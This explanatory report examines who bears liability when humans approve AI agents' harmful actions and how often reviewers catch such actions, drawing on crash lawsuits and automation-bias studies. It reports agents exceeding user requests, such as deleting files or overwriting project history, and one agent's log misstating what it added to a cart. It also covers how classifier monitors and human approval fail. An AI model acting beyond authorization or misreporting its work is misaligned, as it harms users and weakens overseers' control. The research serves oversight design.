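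In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but his share of the fault still reduced what Tesla owed. Tesla's third of the compensatory damages came to more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

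The result depended on who was suing. As Marquette Law School points out, most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. The storage firm faces the same obstacle when the lost files are its own. In 2023 Tesla won outright against a driver, Justine Hsu, whose Model S had hit a median while on Autopilot. A Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing.

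The *Benavides* verdict may be overturned on appeal. Judge Bloom upheld it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026), and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs argue there that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, with the appeal pending, Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

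In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups argue more broadly that manufacturers are not insurers against every reckless user, and that companies will leave out new safety features if adding one obliges them to add more. They also claim that McGee "overrode every safety feature", but in the pre-trial record the parties disputed which features were still active. Their argument about trade-offs is stronger, because a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for hazards that don't exist and cause a collision behind it. Agent developers can make a similar argument about approval requests, since each additional request uses some of the reviewer's limited attention.

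Even if the verdict stands, the case is only loosely comparable to one about approvals. McGee had to watch the road continuously, and the car never prompted him to approve driving through the stop sign. A reviewer receives a specific request and usually has time to answer it, so failing to check it is harder to excuse. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* were also suing over death and injury, so they did not share the storage client's difficulty in showing that tort law covers the loss.

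### The nearest human

Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver for Uber, suffered much more serious personal consequences. Her job was to sit behind the wheel of a self-driving car and take over if necessary. On 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at a phone.

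The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash primarily on Vasquez's distraction, but it also criticised Uber for poorly supervising its drivers and failing to deal with their complacency. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving. It had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

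In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this pattern by comparing the human in an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human becomes a *moral crumple zone* when they take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even though they often had little control over what happened.

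One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes. Elish thought it gave too little attention to a system that had left them out of practice and then handed them control in an emergency.

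The idea describes the criminal side of the Uber case well, although Vasquez was not blameless, having failed to watch the road when that was the whole job. It is less accurate about who pays. Uber paid a settlement, and the *Benavides* jury ordered Tesla to pay despite finding the driver twice as responsible. In the storage example, the employee may take the blame inside the firm and lose the job, but the client will seek its $100,000 from someone who can pay it. If the developer can use the approval click to shift the loss, it will usually shift it to the deployer.

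### How jurors judge people who check machines

Mock-jury experiments about radiologists give some idea of how a jury might react to a reviewer. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed. The researchers randomly varied the role of AI. In one version the radiologist worked without it, in another the AI also missed the bleed, and in a third the AI detected the bleed but the radiologist did not.

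2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 56% of mock jurors sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had caught it. The difference between the first two figures is small enough to be chance. In a second scenario, about a missed lung cancer, just under two thirds sided with the patient both when no AI was used and when the AI had also missed the cancer, compared with 79% when the AI had caught it.

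The storage employee most resembles the radiologist who agreed with the AI when it was wrong. The experiment found no clear sign that jurors treat such a radiologist more harshly or more leniently than one who makes the same mistake without AI. The employee's position would be much worse if the agent had attached a warning that the fourth volume might contain client data, because approving the deletion anyway would look more like ignoring the AI's alarm.

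Some participants were also told how often the AI was wrong when it reported no abnormality. When the AI had agreed with the radiologist, this information reduced support for the patient from half to about a third in one scenario, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Support fell less in the lung cancer scenario, to 56%. The storage firm could similarly try to show that nearly all of the agent's earlier deletions had been correct.

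Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, that tested whether the way radiologists work affects how much they are blamed. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after seeing it. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice.

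These participants read short summaries and did not hear witnesses or argue with other jurors, and they may expect less of an office worker than of a doctor. But the two radiologists gave the same wrong answer and the patient suffered the same harm, so the extra look alone changed many people's minds. A log showing that the storage employee opened the link and studied the list for two minutes might therefore help the firm considerably, even if the employee still approved the deletion.

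## How often do reviewers catch an agent's harmful or mistaken action?

The storage employee's best defence is that most careful people would also have approved the sixtieth request. Researchers have tested such claims, mostly in 2026, by planting dangerous requests or faulty work and counting how many people objected. In most of these experiments, reviewers let through about half or more of the errors.

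### Approval rate and catch rate

The *approval rate* is the share of all requests that reviewers approve, and the *catch rate* is the share of harmful or mistaken requests that they reject. People often quote the approval rate as if it were the catch rate.

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions they catch. Suppose the storage firm's agent makes 1,000 deletion requests, ten of which would destroy clients' files. A reviewer who rejects only those ten approves 99% of the requests, and so does one who approves all ten and rejects ten harmless requests by mistake.

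Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the 97% rate suggests that many users approve reflexively, which may well be true, but it also accepts that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If fewer than 3% of the commands were dangerous, a flawless reviewer could also have approved 97% of them.

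The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they can say no, at least when the agent shows them something worth reading. But people reject plans for many reasons, including a preference for another approach, so the 39% isn't a catch rate either.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares earlier and later reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents' code may have improved. This study, too, can't show which, because it doesn't measure how much of the approved code was actually bad.

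### What the reviewer has to notice

Studies that measure a catch rate test different skills. Some test whether reviewers recognise and refuse a command that would do serious damage, such as one that wipes a disk. Others test whether reviewers find a mistake in work that looks finished, or notice that an act goes beyond what the user asked for, even when the act is harmless or useful.

The storage employee mostly needed to spot a wrong result, because the agent had misclassified a client's archive as unused. If the agent had asked to delete every disk the firm owned, the employee would only have needed to recognise the danger. If the manager had asked only for a list of ways to save money, deleting anything, even the three empty volumes, would have exceeded the request.

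### Refusing a dangerous command

The largest experiment is Anthropic's own, which it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the vendor was watching. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked.)

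Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to show the command, so some of this decline might reflect which testers reached a fiftieth request rather than how people change during a session.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks the ones it considers risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well early and late in a session. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed.

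Those figures also show that the testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers refused six of these, so a company using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. That is a very small gain for interrupting a thousand people all day, though reviewers might look much harder if they saw only the few requests that a classifier flagged as doubtful.

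A catch rate also has to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, because a program that blocked everything would catch 100% of harmful actions. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for either side of this experiment. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. If the newer version is similar, it did not reach its 89% catch rate by blocking indiscriminately.

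Anthropic published the 13.6% catch rate to justify making auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers, so it had an incentive to show that manual review works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. People guarding their own company's database would probably do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, both of which may have raised the catch rate. Even if the rate doubled in real work, most of the dangerous commands would still go through.

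Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, and had a model grade how much harm each one involved and whether the user had asked for it. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database.

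These users were not randomly assigned to one mode or the other. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, so users doing riskier work may well have stayed with manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often an ordinary session goes wrong.

### Requests that nobody reviews

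All these figures apply only when a person sees the request. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests off.

In the screening questions for a study called *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of permission prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is very small, but the participants had little reason to make themselves look more careless than they were.

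*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. In 31, the approval request gave too little information to judge, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports fall into both groups. These reports can't give a catch rate, because people rarely report harm they prevented. They do suggest that in many real accidents, a court would have no careless approval of a particular action to examine, only the user's earlier decision to turn on automatic approval.

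### Spotting a wrong result

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 programmers who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden defect but passed all the checks. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

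In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's bill, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example that came with the task would not necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with hidden defects, and participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the billing one, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

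Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. They rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements on a five-point scale, and they gave a 4 or 5 in 79% of the misses that had a rating. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect. A reviewer's testimony that they felt sure is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the review.

Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself. Doing extra checks was a poor guide, because participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 35 tasks, a relevant check produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those the participant looked at the evidence and didn't recognise it. A log showing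 that someone ran a test therefore doesn't establish that they understood the result.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This fits the idea that a failure makes people alert and a single success makes them relax again. It is one of the least certain results, however, because the 11 tasks came from just six people, and two or three more fixes would have shrunk the gap considerably. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of hidden defects after a visible failure as before one (40% and 39%).

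Participants improved after seeing how their first three solutions had performed, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues caution that practice may explain part of the improvement. The result is still one of the more encouraging in this research, because an employer could easily tell its reviewers what they had missed.

### Wrong answers from a web agent

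Code can be tested, but checking an everyday web task usually means retracing the agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses websites while the user watches and displays a running account of what it does.

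In the first study, participants used an agent to run three errands at once and could correct it at any time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. An approval step with only two buttons might help reviewers notice such an error, but it doesn't help them correct it.

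These are rates of wrong outcomes, not of missed errors. They combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to fix them, and there is no count of the mistakes participants fixed. The later studies separated the agent's mistakes from the participants' failure to catch them by giving people finished work and asking whether it was correct.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

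In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and tested it against the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants.

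The detailed results, however, imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display but nobody rejected with the new one.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed to the increase. The display relied on the agent's own report, so it also ticked requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met. A developer could add such a display in good faith and cite it in court as a safeguard, even if it had made customers more confident in their mistakes.

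Other studies found similar catch rates with different material. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when it runs. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit.

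*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could catch errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

People do even worse when nobody has asked them to look for errors. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied 303 people using agents that someone had tampered with. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, or 25% when an alert interrupted them.

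### Noticing that an act exceeds the request

An agent given a harmless request sometimes also does competent work that nobody asked for, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user never mentioned. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation, separate from incompetence and attacks by outsiders. In about 7,500 test runs, removing the statement of what the user had authorised from the instructions raised the rate of such actions by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model.

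A harmful or mistaken action can be hard to recognise from the approval request alone. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer who saw only a request to delete that job, and didn't know whose it was, would have had no reason to refuse.

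*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this problem. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

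In one study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, they caught 45% of the unsafe requests and approved the rest. With the best of four displays, which spelled out the combined effect of the agent's steps, they caught 76%. They also approved slightly fewer safe requests with that display, 86% instead of 92%.

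These results illustrate why approval rates mislead. If only one request in a hundred had been unsafe and people had behaved the same way, they would have approved about 91% of all requests with the ordinary prompt and 85% with the best display. Nearly all of that difference would come from people refusing more safe requests. The improvement that mattered, from catching 45% of the unsafe requests to catching 76%, would account for about a third of a percentage point.

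People also approve overreach they can plainly see. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, participants who reviewed every action approved 40% of those that went beyond their request. Some may have welcomed the extra help, so these approvals are harder to call mistakes than approvals of destructive commands. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, based on interviews with people who work in software, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

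Automated checks also miss overreach. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, its classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had flagged the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The cases can't provide a human catch rate for comparison, since Anthropic collected some of them because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

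### How rare the errors were

The catch rates in these experiments differ widely. One possible reason is how many errors there were to find.

| Study | What reviewers had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | One task in three | 39% |
| *EduPanel* | A wrong rating | About one rating in four | 44% |
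| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | A breach of the user's instructions | One request in two | 45% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | A wrong answer | One answer in two | 54% |

The study with the rarest errors had the lowest catch rate. This may be a coincidence, since the studies differ in many other ways, but Hossain and colleagues also warn that professional reviewers who rarely see violations may behave differently from their volunteers. The storage employee had seen fifty-nine requests, nearly all trivial, so the employee's situation was much closer to Anthropic's experiment than to a test in which half the requests are bad.

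False alarms are also more of a burden when errors are rare. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. At those rates, if only 10 of 1,000 ratings were wrong, they would catch four or five of the errors and raise 99 false alarms. An employer would soon tire of a reviewer whose objections were wrong more than 95% of the time, even though that reviewer would be doing as well as the experts.

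### A study in which supervision helped

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results for human reviewers. The researchers tested 16 manipulative website designs, such as boxes ticked in advance and questions worded to confuse. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent in eight others. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which had been the most careful of the six the researchers tried.

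People supervising the agent avoided the manipulation at least as often as people working alone for 14 of the 16 designs, and more often for ten. When settings were chosen in advance, for example, 80% of people avoided the manipulation while supervising, compared with 33% alone. Participants also almost always checked the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to, such as before it placed an order. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, and they received a few requests at moments that obviously mattered.

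Participants did well as supervisors largely because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They were no better at recognising the manipulation itself than when they worked alone, and reported noticing nothing in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed tricks elsewhere on the page.

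Objecting was easy in this experiment because participants were watching recordings and only had to skip the rest of the video, with no manager waiting for the purchase. An employee who stopped a real agent as readily would prevent some harm, but would also have to finish many of its tasks by hand.

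## Why do reviewers miss errors and defer to the system?

Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines decades before office workers began approving AI agents' actions. They mostly studied pilots and industrial plant operators, but several of the problems they found also affect people who review agents.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described many of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automated plants partly because they thought human operators were unreliable, but they left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching the automatic system for mistakes. Bainbridge called this monitoring an "impossible task". The company had installed the system because it did the job better than the operator, and a computer can weigh more factors, more quickly, than anyone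 can follow. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

A classic way to keep operators attentive was to have them copy instrument readings into a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" takes even less thought than copying a number, so it doesn't necessarily make a reviewer pay attention either.

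Operators also needed time to understand what was going on. Those who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The storage employee had to judge each deletion without that preparation, in between other work.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice from the system. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The storage employee made a commission error by accepting the agent's label "unused". If the software normally marked risky deletions in red but had not marked this one, approving it would have been an omission error.

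Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds in a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

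The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. At six other events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The participants deferred to the aid even though they thought it made mistakes. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore defer to a system even when they underestimate its accuracy, and a developer's warning that its agent makes mistakes may change their behaviour less than the developer hopes.

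The students with the aid still did better overall because the aid was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. In a lawsuit, the injured party would emphasise the errors such a system caused, while the defendant would point out that it prevented more.

Professionals make these errors too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55%, although the information needed to catch the errors was available.

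*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes both automation bias and complacency largely to how people divide their attention. Complacency means checking too little on a system that seems reliable. It appeared mainly when people had other tasks to do at the same time. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem.

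Some people who make a commission error never look at the contradicting information, others look at it and dismiss it, and others look at it without taking it in. A log could show that the storage employee never opened the link, but not whether an employee dismissed the client's name or failed to notice it.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known recent experiment on automation bias, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

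| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong.

The figures probably overstate the harm from a wrong suggestion. Everyone saw a suggestion for every image, so the gap between the columns also includes the benefit of a right suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not apply directly to medical practice because the AI was simulated.

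*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a newer British study, tested a real product with ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience. They examined 60 cases unaided, then examined them again with AI six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The readers' misses with the AI were omission errors.

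The readers coped better with false alarms. In 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one such case, in which the AI's marks had suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Low scores may have reassured the readers. If so, they were deferring to the AI even when they ignored its alarm. The researchers recommended that vendors focus on reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

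Experience also protected people from false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of healthy scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

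*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar commission errors with chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Omission errors may be the more serious problem for agents. When an agent product asks for approval of some actions and carries out the rest without asking, people have reason to assume the rest are safe. The reviewer may never look at those actions, whereas the radiologists had every image in front of them.

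### A run of successes

People become complacent when a system keeps working. In experiments that Parasuraman and others ran in the 1990s, people monitoring an automated system noticed far fewer of its failures if its reliability had been constant than if it had varied. They monitored it well when it was their only task.

People who use AI agents describe the same change in themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running their programming experiment. One had checked the system's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less is partly reasonable, because a good record is evidence that the next result will also be good. However, success on easy tasks is weak evidence of success on a hard one. The storage employee could learn almost nothing from 59 trivial deletions about whether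 the agent could recognise a dormant archive.

A visible failure can make people careful again. Another interviewee found that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, and said this "snapped me out of it". But a reviewer who approves a harmful action often gets no such signal. No program had opened the client's archive for months, so the client might not have missed it for months, and until then the employee would have counted the sixtieth approval as another success.

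### Rare errors and repeated requests

Attention also declines when there is almost nothing to find. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 research, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

An approval step avoids part of this problem because the software waits for an answer, so nobody can overlook the request. Mackworth's findings therefore apply best to people who watch an agent work and are supposed to step in. Reviewers who answer requests have a task more like the one in a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "no" and stop searching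 sooner.

Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from the number of requests. Each one interrupts the reviewer, and most look alike. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners' permission decisions, cites research showing that people pay less attention to browser warnings and other security messages after repeated exposure. One practitioner complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

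Reviewers may miss errors because errors are rare or because they are tired, and these causes are easy to confuse because they often affect the same reviewer. An employer could reduce fatigue by sending fewer requests, but if it removed requests at random, harmful ones would be just as rare among those that remained.

### What the screen leaves out

Even an alert reviewer cannot judge what the software does not show. In the practitioner study, 63% of survey respondents doubted whether agents do what they claim to be doing. One interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something other than what they had expected. Another said you "can't really perceive" what sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a job, are doing.

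Adding more information can also make review harder. About 42% of the survey respondents sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. In their web-agent studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly found that a list detailed enough to reveal a small mistake was too long to read comfortably, while a short summary could hide the mistake.

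The agent usually writes the summary too. In one of the pizza orders in that research, the participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. An approval screen that describes an action in the agent's words can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

A sensible-looking process can also persuade people to accept a wrong result. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task in a "reasonable" way, and displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. The storage agent, for example, looked for unused disks by checking which ones nobody had opened for months. That method is reasonable and the agent followed it correctly, but it still reached the wrong conclusion about the client's archive.

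AI can reassure people without giving them a new reason to be confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating itself, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

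### When skimming is a sensible choice

Some inattention is a decision about how to spend time. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 requests a day, one in 500 is harmful, and reading each request properly takes 20 seconds. Reading them all takes about 33 minutes a day, so the reviewer spends nearly three hours over a five-day week to come across one harmful request, on average.

If the reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, the reading costs about $167 a week. If careful reading stops half of the harmful requests that would otherwise go through, it pays for itself only when a harmful request does more than about $333 of damage on average. If a typical mistake costs $200 to put right, reading saves $100 a week but costs $167, so it would be cheaper to skim and repair the damage.

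If a harmful request destroys $100,000 worth of files, reading saves an average of $50,000 a week, far more than the $167 worth of time it takes. But the storage employee who spends that time probably won't bear the loss. Suppose the employee has other work to finish, values the lost time at the same $167, and expects a missed deletion to bring them about $300 worth of trouble. Reading then saves the employee only $150 a week, which is less than their time is worth, so they have a reason to skim even though the client could lose $100,000.

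The same can happen to the firm. If its contracts limit what it owes any client to one monthly fee of $300, careful review saves it only $150, unless it worries about its reputation or about claims the limit doesn't cover. The client's expected loss is unchanged, but those who control the reading time bear little of it.

A reviewer can save time by reading selectively. If only one request in ten is a deletion, and all the serious harm comes from deletions, reading just those takes a little over three minutes a day. This works well until a harmful request looks ordinary, such as one to send a file called report.csv to an approved recipient.

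Deadlines leave reviewers less time to check the work. One practitioner with three hours to deliver some work recalled deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." The plan was to generate the code, test whether it worked and ship it. A manager who sets such a deadline partly determines how carefully the employee will review, and an injured client could use that as evidence against the firm.

The time and effort of checking explain some lapses better than others. They easily explain why a reviewer would skip opening a link to save 20 seconds. It's harder to see why they would lead so many of Anthropic's testers to approve an obviously dangerous command that was already on the screen, although those testers had no files of their own to lose. And if the screen lacks the information needed to recognise the harm, even the most conscientious reviewer gains nothing by spending more time reading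 it.

### How practitioners describe their choices

*Let the Agent Do It?* is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. Some looked only at particular details, such as the file name or command.

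Most respondents said they adjusted their attention to the risk. About 77% checked more carefully when the request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did the same for unexpected requests. Some were more careful at work than on personal projects, or less careful when the agent was confined to an isolated environment. This is roughly how people would behave if they weighed the effort of checking against the harm it could prevent.

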